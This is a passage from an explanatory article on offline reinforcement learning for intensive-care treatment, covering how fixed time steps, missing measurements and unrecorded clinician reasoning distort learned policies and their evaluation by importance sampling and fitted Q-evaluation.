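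A policy trained by trial and error in the simulator acted as the clinician. The team deliberately chose a version that achieved about 70–80% of the policy's best performance, to leave room for improvement. They made four versions of the same dataset from its decisions. One kept the natural intervals, one treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and two averaged the data into two-hour or four-hour steps, with treatments shifted as Tang and colleagues recommend. The team then trained three algorithms on each version. One imitated the simulated clinician, and the other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, were designed to improve on it while staying close to actions in the data.

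With natural intervals, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Performance fell with each coarser version. Every policy from the four-hour data did worse than the clinician whose decisions it had learned from, and scored as much as 60% lower than policies from the unprocessed data. The scores combine time in a healthy glucose range with heavy penalties for extreme values, so 60% is not a difference in deaths. With resampled data, only one method outperformed the clinician, and it did so modestly, using the ten-minute version.

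The team also checked whether fitted Q-evaluation would have detected the problem. For the unprocessed and ten-minute data, its estimates were close to what the policies achieved in the simulator. For the two-hour and four-hour data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, and these policies at best equalled the clinician. The evaluation learned from the same averaged table as the policy, so a reversed pair that made an action look good affected both. A research team with only past records would have seen a promising result and might have proposed a clinical trial.

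The ten-minute data had no averages and no reversed pairs, but still led to weaker policies. Frost and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on them learns to choose doses as if each could be corrected ten minutes later, so it can do harm if a dose runs for two hours. But these policies also gave disappointing results when they could change the dose every ten minutes. The team suspects that small errors accumulate, since one two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate decisions.

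The 60% figure may not apply to sepsis. The simulated clinician made a decision about every 65 minutes on average and never waited more than two hours, so each four-hour step merged several decisions. Sepsis teams often revisit fluids and vasopressors less frequently, so less would be lost. The four-hour policies also never acted on a four-hour schedule, because the simulator required decisions either every ten minutes or at random intervals. The results therefore combine the harm from distorted data with the harm from an unfamiliar schedule.

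The simulator also chose decision times without regard to the patient's glucose. In a real unit, nurses return sooner to patients who worry them, so resampling might do more harm there because it discards information that the simulated timing did not contain. Frost and colleagues think it could also do less harm, because their virtual patients had very few variables, which may have made the policies unusually sensitive to the loss of any one of them. No glucose reading was ever missing, so the trial tested irregularly timed decisions but not irregular measurement. There is strong evidence that fixed steps can distort both learning and evaluation, but the size of the effect in intensive care is unknown.

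### Whether shorter steps are better

Shortening the time steps should reduce the error they introduce. *Sequential Regressions for Continuous-Time Causal Inference with Treatment-Assigned-At-Visit Interventions* (2026) illustrates why with simulated patients who stop a treatment partway through an interval. A fixed-step method counts them as treated for the whole interval, and the error generally grows with the interval's width.

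Short steps have drawbacks too. They create more gaps, as the daily blood test shows, and make policies harder to evaluate. Importance sampling relies on patients whose doctors happened to treat them much as the policy would have. Suppose doctor and policy have a 95% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps. Over eighty hours, they would agree at every step for about 36% of patients with four-hour steps, but for under 2% with one-hour steps. Lu and colleagues conclude that shorter steps would be better with unlimited data, but can make the learned policy unstable with a real dataset.

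Lu and colleagues compared policies learned with one-hour and four-hour steps for 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The one-hour policy recommended a vasopressor in 60% of steps and the four-hour policy in 71%. Part of this increase occurs because a longer step is more likely to include some vasopressor. The doctors' figure also rose, from 16% to 26%, although their treatment was the same. The increase in fluids is harder to explain this way, because the policy's figure rose from 32% to 68% while the doctors' rose only from 40% to 49%.

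Other choices mattered just as much. When Lu and colleagues left earlier treatment out of the patient's state, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every step. Rewarding long-term survival instead of short-term improvement led the policy to recommend high doses of fluid more often. Repeating the training with different random starting values changed how the policy used vasopressors but barely changed its estimated value. The comparison of step lengths used the best of five such repeats for each setting, so chance may explain some of the difference. A larger worry is that doctors cannot use the usual score to decide which of several very different policies to trust.

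Sun and Tang made a more controlled comparison of steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using 18,377 MIMIC-III stays. Policies with different step lengths are normally tested on different versions of the records, so to make the comparison fair, they evaluated every policy on all four versions. For example, they repeated a four-hour action four times for the one-hour records, and they converted short actions into long ones by a similar rule. Survival earned 100 points and death none, so a score is the estimated percentage of patients who would survive. The doctors scored 94.1.

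| Policy's step | One-hour records | Two-hour records | Four-hour records | Eight-hour records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Effective number of stays | 26–50 | 45–81 | 144–163 | 306–341 |

The table shows results from the more stable of two training methods. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours performed best overall, and the two-hour policy never scores below the doctors. But the evidence is weak. The last row gives the number of stays that in effect determine each score, out of a test set of about 2,750. The highest score, 97.6, depends on the equivalent of 26 stays, which would typically include one or two deaths. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and with the other training method the eight-hour policy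 had the highest score on the one-hour records.

All of these scores also come from stepped records with shifted treatments, the same combination that inflated estimates in the diabetes simulator. If four-hour steps do make a sepsis policy worse, this kind of comparison might not show it. Still, Sun and Tang establish that nobody has a good empirical reason to treat four hours as the default.

### Keeping the natural intervals

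A *semi-Markov decision process* lets each decision last as long as it did in the record. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, show how to adapt existing offline methods to it by changing the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *ρ* + *γ*ᵏ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

Here *k* is the time until the next decision and *ρ* is the discounted total of the rewards during that time. Suppose that *γ* is 0.99 per hour, a treatment leads to a stable state worth 60, and there are no rewards before the next decision. The treatment is worth 59.4 if the next decision comes after one hour and 53.2 if it comes after twelve. A method that counts every decision as one step would assign 59.4 to both.

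Fatemi and colleagues first tried this in a small grid world, where an agent earned points for reaching a goal and lost points for crossing a particular row. Its moves covered different numbers of squares. The ordinary methods counted each move as one step, so they chose a route that only seemed quicker and lost points for crossing the row. The semi-Markov versions found the best route.

The researchers then studied warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, using data on 28,444 patients from four sets of trial records. The patients' visits were between one day and three months apart, with an average of 23 days. When the researchers divided this time into one-day steps, a typical interval contained one real decision and 22 invented ones to leave the dose alone, and the resulting policy nearly always did so. The semi-Markov policy raised and lowered doses in much the same proportions as the doctors,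 with slightly more increases. This shows that it avoided an obvious failure, but it doesn't show that its doses were better. Adding the time between visits as an extra input to an ordinary method did not work, because the data became too sparse for the program to learn from.

Using natural intervals still leaves gaps to fill. Fatemi and colleagues rewarded each day on which the patient's clotting measure was within its target range, so they had to estimate the measure between visits. They did this by drawing a straight line from one result to the next. They argue that this is a smaller assumption than also inventing states and treatments, and that the medical literature on warfarin supports it. A straight line would be much less credible for the lactate of a patient in septic shock.

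Another difficulty in intensive care is that the record seldom shows when somebody made a decision. A nurse who sees a glucose of 7.0 and leaves the pump alone has decided to keep the dose the same, but the chart may contain only the reading. The simulated data marked every decision, including those that changed nothing. An analyst who works from real records must either guess when decisions were made or include only the dose changes, in which case the policy is trained mostly on patients who needed a change.

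The length of an interval can be informative in the same way as a missing value. If a doctor returns after twenty minutes because the patient's skin looks mottled, but nobody charts the mottling, a semi-Markov method will use the short interval without the reason for it. A policy could then associate a treatment with frequent visits and poor outcomes when the patient's uncharted condition caused all three. Some newer methods learn when to measure or intervene as well as how much to give, so their advice at least includes timing. According to *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), existing methods of this kind do not explicitly guarantee the patient's safety between interventions.

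## How missing values mislead a learned treatment rule

A policy learned from incomplete records can aim to make the best use of what the record shows, including which values are missing, or to give each patient the treatment that suits their true condition. The first aim is more modest, and an analyst can sometimes achieve it even when the data are MNAR and the missing values can't be recovered. But this works only if clinicians chose treatments for reasons that are in the record, and intensive-care doctors often act on information that nobody charts.

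### The best policy for the record and the best policy for the patient

Let *H* stand for a patient's recorded history up to a decision, including its gaps, and *S* for the patient's full condition, of which *H* shows only a part. *Y*(*a*) is the outcome the patient would have after treatment *a*, with higher values better. The two aims are then:

record-based policy: choose the *a* with the highest E[*Y*(*a*) | *H*]

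condition-based policy: choose the *a* with the highest E[*Y*(*a*) | *S*]

The condition-based policy does at least as well on average because it uses more information. But no hospital can follow it for a patient whose lactate nobody has measured, so it serves mainly as a benchmark. The difference between the two policies' average results is the most that better measurement could add.

To learn the record-based policy, an analyst relies on this equation:

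E[*Y*(*a*) | *H*] = E[*Y* | *H*, received *a*]

The right-hand side is the average outcome of past patients who had the same recorded history and received treatment *a*, so the analyst can calculate it. It contains neither the missing lactate nor the probability that lactate is missing. A gap is one more fact in *H*, like a blood pressure of 70, so even a strongly MNAR gap does no harm. For a series of decisions, the Bellman equation works the same way with *H* as the state.

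Three conditions have to hold:

- Clinicians' treatment choices depended only on *H*, apart from influences unrelated to the outcome, such as which doctor was on duty.
- Clinicians used every treatment often enough in patients with each kind of history.
- Staff go on measuring as they did in the records, so that a gap keeps its meaning.

The first two assumptions are standard in research on treatment effects. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) calls them unconfoundedness and overlap, and points out that an analyst can check only overlap from the data.

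The first condition applies to treatments but not to tests. The equation still holds if a doctor decides whether to order a lactate test by looking at the patient's skin, as long as the doctor then chooses the vasopressor dose from the chart alone. But a doctor who has just looked at the patient would probably use what they saw when choosing the dose.

The condition can also fail when the reason for a treatment is recorded but the program does not use it. The AI Clinician's state did not distinguish a fresh lactate result from an old one carried forward. If doctors treated patients differently when the result was old, their choices depended on something in *H* that the state left out.

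### A thousand patients with the same apparent lactate

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have no lactate result, and a program fills in the same normal value for all of them. Their other recorded data are identical, so they share one state, although 200 are sick and 800 are well. A vasopressor would cut the sick patients' mortality from 40% to 20%, while 2% of the well patients would die with or without it. Treating everyone would lead to 40 + 16 = 56 deaths (5.6%), and treating no one would lead to 80 + 16 = 96 deaths (9.6%).

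Suppose first that doctors decide whom to treat by tossing a coin. They treat 100 of the sick patients and 400 of the well ones, and 28 of these 500 die (5.6%). Of the 500 untreated patients, 48 die (9.6%). Both death rates are exactly right, even though the program has the wrong lactate value for every sick patient, so it correctly learns to treat everyone in this state.

Real doctors would look at the patients and might notice cold, mottled skin that nobody charts. Suppose this leads them to treat 150 of the sick patients and 50 of the well ones.

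| | Treated | Untreated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick | 30 deaths among 150 | 20 deaths among 50 |
| Well | 1 death among 50 | 15 deaths among 750 |
| As the record shows them | 31 deaths among 200 (15.5%) | 35 deaths among 800 (4.4%) |

The drug halves mortality among the sick and harms nobody, yet recorded mortality is more than three times as high among treated patients as among untreated ones. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, as in the AI Clinician, the program calculates a value of 69 for treating and about 91 for not treating. The doctors' choices have a value of 86.8, since 66 of the 1,000 patients died. The program learns never to treat, and predicts that this will reduce mortality from 6.6% to 4.4%. Never treating would actually raise mortality to 9.6%, or 30 more deaths per 1,000 patients than under the doctors.

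This is another case of confounding, because the patients' hidden condition influenced both their treatment and their outcome. More records of the same kind would not help, and neither would a missingness indicator, since all 1,000 patients have the same gap. Without assumptions about the doctors' reasons, the records show only that mortality would be between 3.1% and 83.1% if everyone received the drug, and between 3.5% and 23.5% if nobody did. If nurses had charted the mottled skin, and it reliably identified the sick patients, the program could have found the benefit by comparing mortality among the sick, which was 20% with the drug and 40% without it.

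In the same example, the best policy based on the records can lead to more deaths than one based on each patient's actual condition. If the drug raised the well patients' mortality from 2% to 3%, the best record-based policy would still be to treat everyone, with 64 deaths. If doctors knew each patient's condition, they could treat only the 200 sick patients, and total deaths would fall to 56. No analysis of these records could prevent those eight extra deaths, but a lactate test for every patient might.

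### Too little treatment and too much

The AI Clinician's published results contain a sign of this problem. For comparison, its developers scored a policy that never gave fluids or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. Septic patients are very unlikely to do better with no treatment, but the program in the invented example produces the same result.

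Jeter and colleagues blame the scoring method, importance sampling, which bases the zero-drug policy's score almost entirely on untreated patients. About two thirds of the patients in the study never received a vasopressor. Importance sampling should correct for this by giving extra weight to the few sick patients whom doctors left untreated. But it can correct only for illness that the state captures, so unrecorded severity would produce a high score for the zero-drug policy.

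They also suggest that the weighting taught the AI Clinician to avoid treating the sickest patients. This is less convincing, because the program learned each policy from counts of how patients moved between states. The developers used the weighting later, when they scored the 500 policies and chose one.

In their own re-creation, Jeter and colleagues used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, 40% of whom died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which implies a mortality of about 30%. But in one patient's chart that they show, the policy recommended no treatment during much of a fifteen-hour period in which blood pressure was often below the usual target. One patient cannot establish how common this was, but the problem was not apparent from the estimated value.

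Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found the opposite fault when they rebuilt the AI Clinician using its developers' code and 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions. They looked for patients for whom the policy recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good outcomes. They then used the model to simulate what would happen to these patients and compared the results with the doctors' notes.

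In one state, nearly all the measurements were normal. Doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen only 6 times out of 632. All six of those patients survived, while 13 of the 161 patients who received the common treatment died. Even if the aggressive treatment made no difference, there was about a 60% chance that all six would survive.

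A program that picks the best of up to 25 averages will often pick one that looks good by chance, because averages from small groups vary the most. The AI Clinician's minimum of five cases was too low to prevent this. Ji and colleagues found that in the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment, it had been tried about six times per state on average. The doctors' usual choice involved no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87. The same policy can also suffer from confounding, which can make a common treatment look harmful while small samples make a rare one look excellent.

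The state left out one patient's heart bypass surgery and another's advanced lung cancer, although both were in the notes. The first patient was recovering well, and the doctors had already reduced or stopped the fluids and vasopressors. The policy would have restarted both, even though an earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in the lungs. For the second patient, all five simulations predicted survival for at least 90 days, but the real patient moved to comfort care 12 days after the study window and died soon afterwards. Better use of the existing record might have helped.

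The simulated patients also recovered implausibly fast. Of those who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were still on a vasopressor at discharge, compared with 4.9% of the real patients. One reason is that the model treated the cut-off after 20 time steps as a discharge. Case reviews like these can reveal faults that don't show up in an average score, though they can't measure how often a policy is wrong.

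### Apparent gains in a stroke registry

Confounding can also make a new policy look better than doctors' decisions when it may be no better. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using 44,894 of the 129,033 patients in a Korean registry. The policy chose among six treatments, and the reward depended mainly on a disability score after three months, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

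The learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors under fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who worsened in the first three days, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002). One point on the disability score equals 0.167 on this scale, so even the larger advantage is only about 6% of a point.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. A separate model predicted each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and Rhee subtracted this prediction from the actual result. A patient who did better than predicted then received a positive reward, however severe the stroke.

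| Reward | Learned policy's advantage | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with prediction | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both compared with prediction | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

With disability after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. It differs from the invented example because the severity was recorded and available to the policy.

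Subtracting a number fixed before treatment lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so an accurate evaluation would report the same difference between policies as before. The reported difference changed, which suggests that FQE had not properly separated severity from the effects of treatment. Chance may also have contributed, and so may the removal of an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery from the adjusted reward. The estimates were unstable. When Rhee adjusted the disability score but not the penalty for early worsening, the advantage of 0.0101 became a disadvantage of 0.0065.

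A common check on confounding did not reveal the problem. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For the 0.0101 advantage it was 18.37, which looks very reassuring. Rhee argues that the E-value does not cover confounding that enters through the reward. But Rhee calculated it from the ratio of the advantage to its standard error, so a tiny effect can get a large E-value if the estimate is precise. The value of 18.37 is therefore little evidence that the result was robust.

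Missing data also weakened the study because part of the reward depended on a stroke severity score taken after 24 hours. About 80% of the records lacked this score, and that part of the reward counted as zero for those patients. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also have removed up to about 27% of any true benefit. The study gives good reason to distrust the original advantage, though it cannot rule out a very small real one.

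### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

When a patient moves to comfort care, doctors may stop the vasopressor while lactate is still rising. A program that has no record of the move may learn that high lactate calls for less treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) looked for this pattern in two policies trained on MIMIC-III.

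One policy, MedDT, is a network that mainly imitates doctors by predicting the next dose from the patient's measurements, earlier doses and the total reward still to come. The other, HCT-RL, does not receive earlier doses and also learns which treatments lead to higher rewards. MedDT matched the doctors' doses much more closely and had a slightly higher FQE score (65.3 versus 63.4).

Ren and Liao then set all the lactate values in each test patient's record to one fixed level, changed nothing else, and repeated this for 15 levels from low to very high. Sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so treatment should increase as lactate rises. HCT-RL's combined dose of fluids and vasopressors rose by about 10%. MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderately high levels, then partly recovered at the highest.

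The test shows that a policy can score well and still respond dangerously to lactate, but comfort care is only one possible explanation for that response. The data did not record the goals of care, so Ren and Liao could not check whether the response came from patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn. They followed the data preparation used by the AI Clinician's developers, who had tried to exclude such patients. The lactate result also comes from one training run of each policy, and changing lactate alone creates some implausible patients, with extreme lactate and otherwise healthy measurements.

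It is also unclear why HCT-RL did better. Ren and Liao partly credit a weighting step that reduces the influence of common actions, which they say include withdrawing treatment. But if withdrawal is rare among patients with similar measurements, this step would give it more influence. HCT-RL differs from MedDT in several ways, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

A program that learns from outcomes instead of imitating doctors would make a different mistake. Suppose that 105 comfort-care patients, all untreated and all dying, join the 1,000 patients in the invented example. Untreated mortality rises from 4.4% to 15.5%, the same as treated mortality. The drug now appears to make no difference, because some doctors withheld it from patients who were well and others from patients who were dying. With more comfort-care patients, the drug would appear beneficial,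 but only because more of the untreated patients were already dying.

### Accounting for more of what doctors knew

The simplest correction is to compare treated and untreated patients who were alike in more respects. Doutreligne and colleagues tested this in MIMIC-IV with albumin, a protein solution that doctors sometimes add to ordinary fluids for sepsis. They could check their estimates against randomised trials, which had found that albumin does not change mortality on average. Of about 18,000 patients, the 3,559 who received albumin were much sicker. Their lactate averaged 3.7 mmol/L, compared with 2.8 for the others, and 80% received vasopressors, compared with 42%. As the team adjusted for more of these differences, their estimates came to agree with the trials.

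Recorded data can therefore be enough to answer some treatment questions, even though lactate was missing for a quarter of these patients. But whether to give albumin is a single decision, and the answer can be checked against trials. A policy that sets a dose every four hours usually cannot be checked this way, and an analyst cannot tell from the record whether the adjustment is complete.

### When a later gap spoils an earlier target

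Other corrections deal with particular kinds of missing data, but none would fix the problem in the example of the 1,000 patients unless the record contained the doctors' reasons or a usable substitute for them.

Sun, Su and Fu (2023), in *Weighted Q-learning for optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates*, address measurements that are missing not at random (MNAR). They studied fluids for sepsis in two stages, the first 3 hours of intensive care and the next 21 hours. At each stage, patients received either less than 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight or at least 30 mL per kilogram. The outcome was the SOFA score after 24 hours, which is higher when organ failure is worse.

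Q-learning works backwards, starting with the second stage, where it estimates how the final SOFA score depends on the patient's history and the second treatment. It then calculates the score each patient could expect with the better second treatment and uses it as the target for learning the first treatment. This calculation needs the patient's blood pressure and other vital signs at three hours. If nobody charted them, the patient has no target, even though the final SOFA score is on record.

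At the second stage, the analyst can leave out patients with gaps if the gaps do not depend on the final score once history and treatment are taken into account. The remaining patients may be sicker than average, but their expected score for a given blood pressure and treatment is the same as in the full group. At the first stage, leaving patients out causes bias because it removes those whose condition at three hours was good enough for staff to chart less.

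In an invented example, 100 patients with the same early history receive a large volume of fluid. After three hours, 60 are doing well, with an expected SOFA score of 4, and 40 are doing badly, with an expected score of 10. The average is 6.4. Nurses chart all the vital signs for 30 of those doing well and 36 of those doing badly, so the average among patients with complete data is 7.3. If a small volume leads to an average of 7.0 and every patient who receives it has complete data, a program that learns only from complete data will wrongly choose the small volume, because 7.0 is lower than 7.3 but higher than the true average of 6.4.

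Inverse probability weighting can correct this. Those doing well had a 50% chance of having a target and those doing badly a 90% chance, and with weights of 1/0.5 and 1/0.9 the average is again 6.4. The difficulty is that the analyst cannot observe these chances, since they depend on the very target that is missing. Sun and colleagues model them as

P(target available) = 1 / (1 + exp[*s*(*u*) + *γ* · target])

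Here *u* is part of the recorded history, *s* can be any function of it, and *γ* measures how strongly availability depends on the target itself. Estimating *γ* requires a shadow variable. Sun and colleagues used sex and body weight, which are related to sepsis severity but, they argue, do not otherwise affect whether nurses chart vital signs. The estimate is the *γ* at which the weighted patients match the whole group in sex and weight.

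They applied this to 973 MIMIC-III patients, 67% of whom had complete data at the second stage.

| Method | Estimated improvement in SOFA score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted, with sex and weight as shadow variables | 1.46 | 1.08 to 1.83 |
| Complete cases only | 1.19 | 0.86 to 1.52 |
| Multiple imputation | 1.09 | 0.85 to 1.34 |
| Vital signs left out | 0.91 | 0.69 to 1.14 |

The weighted method has the highest estimate, but the intervals overlap, and nobody knows the true improvement under any of these policies. The higher estimate could reflect a better policy or an overestimate. The simulations are better evidence for the method because Sun and colleagues knew the right answers. In the simulations, the weighted method chose the best treatment more often than complete-case analysis or multiple imputation, including when its model of the missing data was somewhat wrong.

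Sex and weight might still affect charting directly, since larger patients, for example, may be harder to measure. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried a range of values for *γ* without using a shadow variable. The estimated improvement rose from 1.18 when *γ* was 0 to 1.49 when it was 1.25, the highest value they considered plausible. The benefit remained at every value they tried, but its size depended on the assumed value of *γ*, which could not be determined from the data.

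The method also assumes that treatments and outcomes are fully recorded, that the gaps do not depend on later events except through the earlier history and treatment, and that the models of expected scores are correct. Unlike the record-based policy, it allows for doctors responding to a blood pressure that they saw but nobody charted, because it learns from patients whose blood pressure is on record. It still assumes that doctors do not respond to anything outside the chosen variables, such as mottled skin.

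The policy is therefore closer to the condition-based aim. It recommends a treatment based on the patient's blood pressure, so if nobody has measured the blood pressure, staff must measure or estimate it before using the policy.

*Robust estimation of optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates* (Sun, Fu and Su, 2025) relaxes one of these assumptions. If the second-stage model is wrong, the first-stage targets and the weights calculated from them are wrong too. The newer method replaces the fixed formulas for expected scores with flexible curves. It also chooses weights that make the treated and untreated groups alike, then searches directly for the policy with the best estimated value.

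In a simulation of a single decision with 500 patients, the new method chose the right treatment for 96% of them, compared with 62% for ordinary Q-learning with a wrong formula and 99% for Q-learning with the right formula and no missing data. All the methods started with the correct general form for the policy, which made the task easier than a real one. For several stages, the new method still needs a shadow variable and assumes that doctors based their decisions only on the chosen variables.

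Neither version would be easy to apply to a system like the AI Clinician. Performance in the 2023 simulations fell when a third stage was added, because errors pass from each stage to the one before. The final stage also needs patients with complete data throughout. If each of 18 steps had complete data for 67% of patients, and the gaps were independent, fewer than one in a thousand patients would have no gaps, or about 13 of the AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions.

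### When the treatment itself is missing

Weighted Q-learning assumes that treatment records are complete, but those in intensive-care databases often are not. *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing* (Sundberg, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) considers a single yes-or-no treatment that is unknown for some patients whose outcomes and other data are known. The usual approach is to leave these patients out. This is valid if whether the treatment record is missing depends only on data from before the treatment, but not if it also depends on the outcome.

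Suppose that doctors assign a drug at random to 100 of 200 similar patients. Twenty of the treated patients die, and 40 of the untreated patients die. After each death, staff review the case and complete the drug chart, but half of the survivors' charts are lost. The remaining charts show 20 deaths among 60 treated patients and 40 among 70 untreated ones, so mortality appears to be 33% with the drug and 57% without it, instead of 20% and 40%.

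The correction uses each patient's outcome and other data to estimate the chance that they were treated. Of the 70 survivors with charts, 40 received the drug, so each survivor without a chart counts as four sevenths of a treated patient and three sevenths of an untreated one. This brings the number of treated survivors to 80 and untreated survivors to 60, and mortality returns to 20% among treated patients and 40% among untreated patients.

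The method requires treatment records to be missing at random (MAR). Among patients with the same outcome and other data, the chance that treatment was recorded must not depend on whether the patient received the drug. Sundberg and colleagues prove that, with enough data and accurate enough models, their estimator is also more precise than leaving out patients with missing treatment records, even when leaving them out would be valid. They therefore recommend it whenever analysts are unsure which kind of missing data they have.

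They tested it with simulated data and with two randomised experiments, one on voter turnout and one on school class sizes, from which they deleted some of the treatment records. When the gaps depended on the outcome, estimates from complete cases stayed biased however large the simulated sample was. But when most treatments were known, the biased method still chose almost equally good policies, because it ranked people correctly by how much they would benefit.

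The method is harder to apply to intensive-care records because it needs to know which patients have a missing treatment record. Hospital databases usually list only the drugs that patients received, so an untreated patient and one with a missing record look the same. Staff are also more likely to document a drug they gave than a decision not to give one, which would make the gaps MNAR. Like weighted Q-learning, the method also assumes that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment, so the vasopressor would still look harmful even if all 1,000 patients in the earlier example had complete drug charts.

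## Missing outcomes, shortened stays and the estimated value of a policy

Even with complete drug charts, an analyst cannot judge a policy without knowing how patients fared, and many records stop before that is clear. A patient who recovers quickly may leave intensive care after twelve hours, and nobody then records the organ-failure scores the analyst planned to use as rewards. If most patients who leave early are doing well, the remaining data make their treatment look worse than it was.

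The extent of the harm depends on how the analyst estimates the policy's value. The two main methods are importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. For each step of a stay, the analyst divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment, *π*, by the probability that the clinicians would, *μ*. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay:

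*w* = [*π*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) / *μ*(*a*₁ | *s*₁)] × [*π*(*a*₂ | *s*₂) / *μ*(*a*₂ | *s*₂)] × …

In an invented example, a policy gives a vasopressor 90% of the time in a certain state, and the clinicians gave it 30% of the time. Four patients each spend two steps in that state. The reward is 100 points for survival and −100 for death.

| Vasopressor given | Weight | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At both steps | 3 × 3 = 9 | Survived |
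| At the first step only | 3 × 0.14 = 0.43 | Survived |
| At the second step only | 0.14 × 3 = 0.43 | Died |
| At neither step | 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02 | Survived |

Multiplying each outcome by its weight and averaging over the four patients gives about 226, which is impossible when the best outcome is worth 100. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

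estimated value = Σ *wG* / Σ *w*

Here *G* is the discounted total of a patient's rewards. The estimate is now 91, but it would have been −91 if the first patient had died. The AI Clinician's developers used this version, and *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses it for policies learned from MIMIC-IV. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of patients grows.

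Liang and colleagues give the usual formula for how many patients in effect determine the result:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

For the four patients it is 1.2. Long stays make the problem worse because doctors rarely match the policy at every step, so the estimate may come almost entirely from patients with shorter stays.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

FQE avoids these products of ratios. The analyst starts with a model that gives every state and treatment a value of zero, then calculates a target for each recorded step:

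target = *r* + *γ* · Σ *π*(*a*′ | *s*′) *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

This is the Bellman equation with the policy's own choice in place of the best one. The analyst refits the model to predict these targets and repeats the process until the predictions for the earliest decisions reflect the final outcomes. The policy's value is the average *Q* of its choices in patients' first states.

Suppose a patient received no drug at noon and was in a worse state by 4 pm. The policy would give a vasopressor in that state, and the model estimates the value of doing so at 70. With *γ* at 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the noon decision is 69.3, even if the doctor gave no drug at 4 pm and the patient died. FQE can therefore learn from patients whose doctors departed from the policy, but the target depends on the accuracy of the model's estimate of 70. FQE also needs the 4 pm state, so if the patient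 left the unit at 3 pm, the noon decision has no target.

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two methods. It starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct for the model's errors on actual patients. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the model or the estimated treatment probabilities are right, but neither will be right if doctors acted on signs that nobody charted.

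Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, criticise sepsis researchers for choosing among these methods inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare. Even methods with similar names can differ. The "direct method" in the paper's own comparison estimates future rewards under the clinicians' treatment and then averages over the policy's choices. It therefore scores a policy as if clinicians chose every treatment after the first step, whereas FQE assumes the policy continues to choose them.

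Luo and colleagues compared ten policies on MIMIC-III using nine evaluation measures, three reward designs and 13 groups of patients, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The apparent performance of the learning algorithms changed considerably with the measure and the reward, and in some cases random treatment scored higher than a learned policy. They recommend always including crude policies in the comparison, such as treating at random, giving everybody the maximum dose or giving nobody any. If one of these outscores the clinicians, the evaluation is probably faulty.

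They also removed patients with a gap in the middle of their records. This avoided the mistake of some earlier researchers, who had joined the steps on either side of such a gap as if no time had passed. But if staff chart less for patients who are doing well, the remaining patients are sicker than average.

### How discharge, death and lost follow-up affect the reward

If the only reward is survival at 90 days, an early discharge doesn't have to leave the outcome missing, as long as someone later finds out whether the patient is alive. If nobody does, and the analyst counts every patient without a recorded death as a survivor, the analyst will overestimate the benefit of treatments after which patients are discharged and then die within the 90 days.

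Many studies instead reward each step, for example for a fall in the SOFA score of organ failure. Treating discharge as the end of the problem then gives all the missing later rewards a value of zero, which may be badly wrong. Early discharge lowers a patient's total reward if each stable step adds 5 points, but raises it if each step subtracts a point. In the second case, early death also raises the total unless death carries its own penalty.

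A patient discharged to an ordinary ward still has a SOFA score, even if nobody calculates it, but a dead patient does not. Analysts usually assign a large penalty for death instead, and Wang and colleagues warn that the size of the penalty can strongly affect the result. The timing of a death can also reflect a decision to stop treatment. Ren and Liao cite research in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. In a unit near the top of that range, the last recorded dose is weak evidence of why a patient died when they did.

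### When the remaining patients give a biased value

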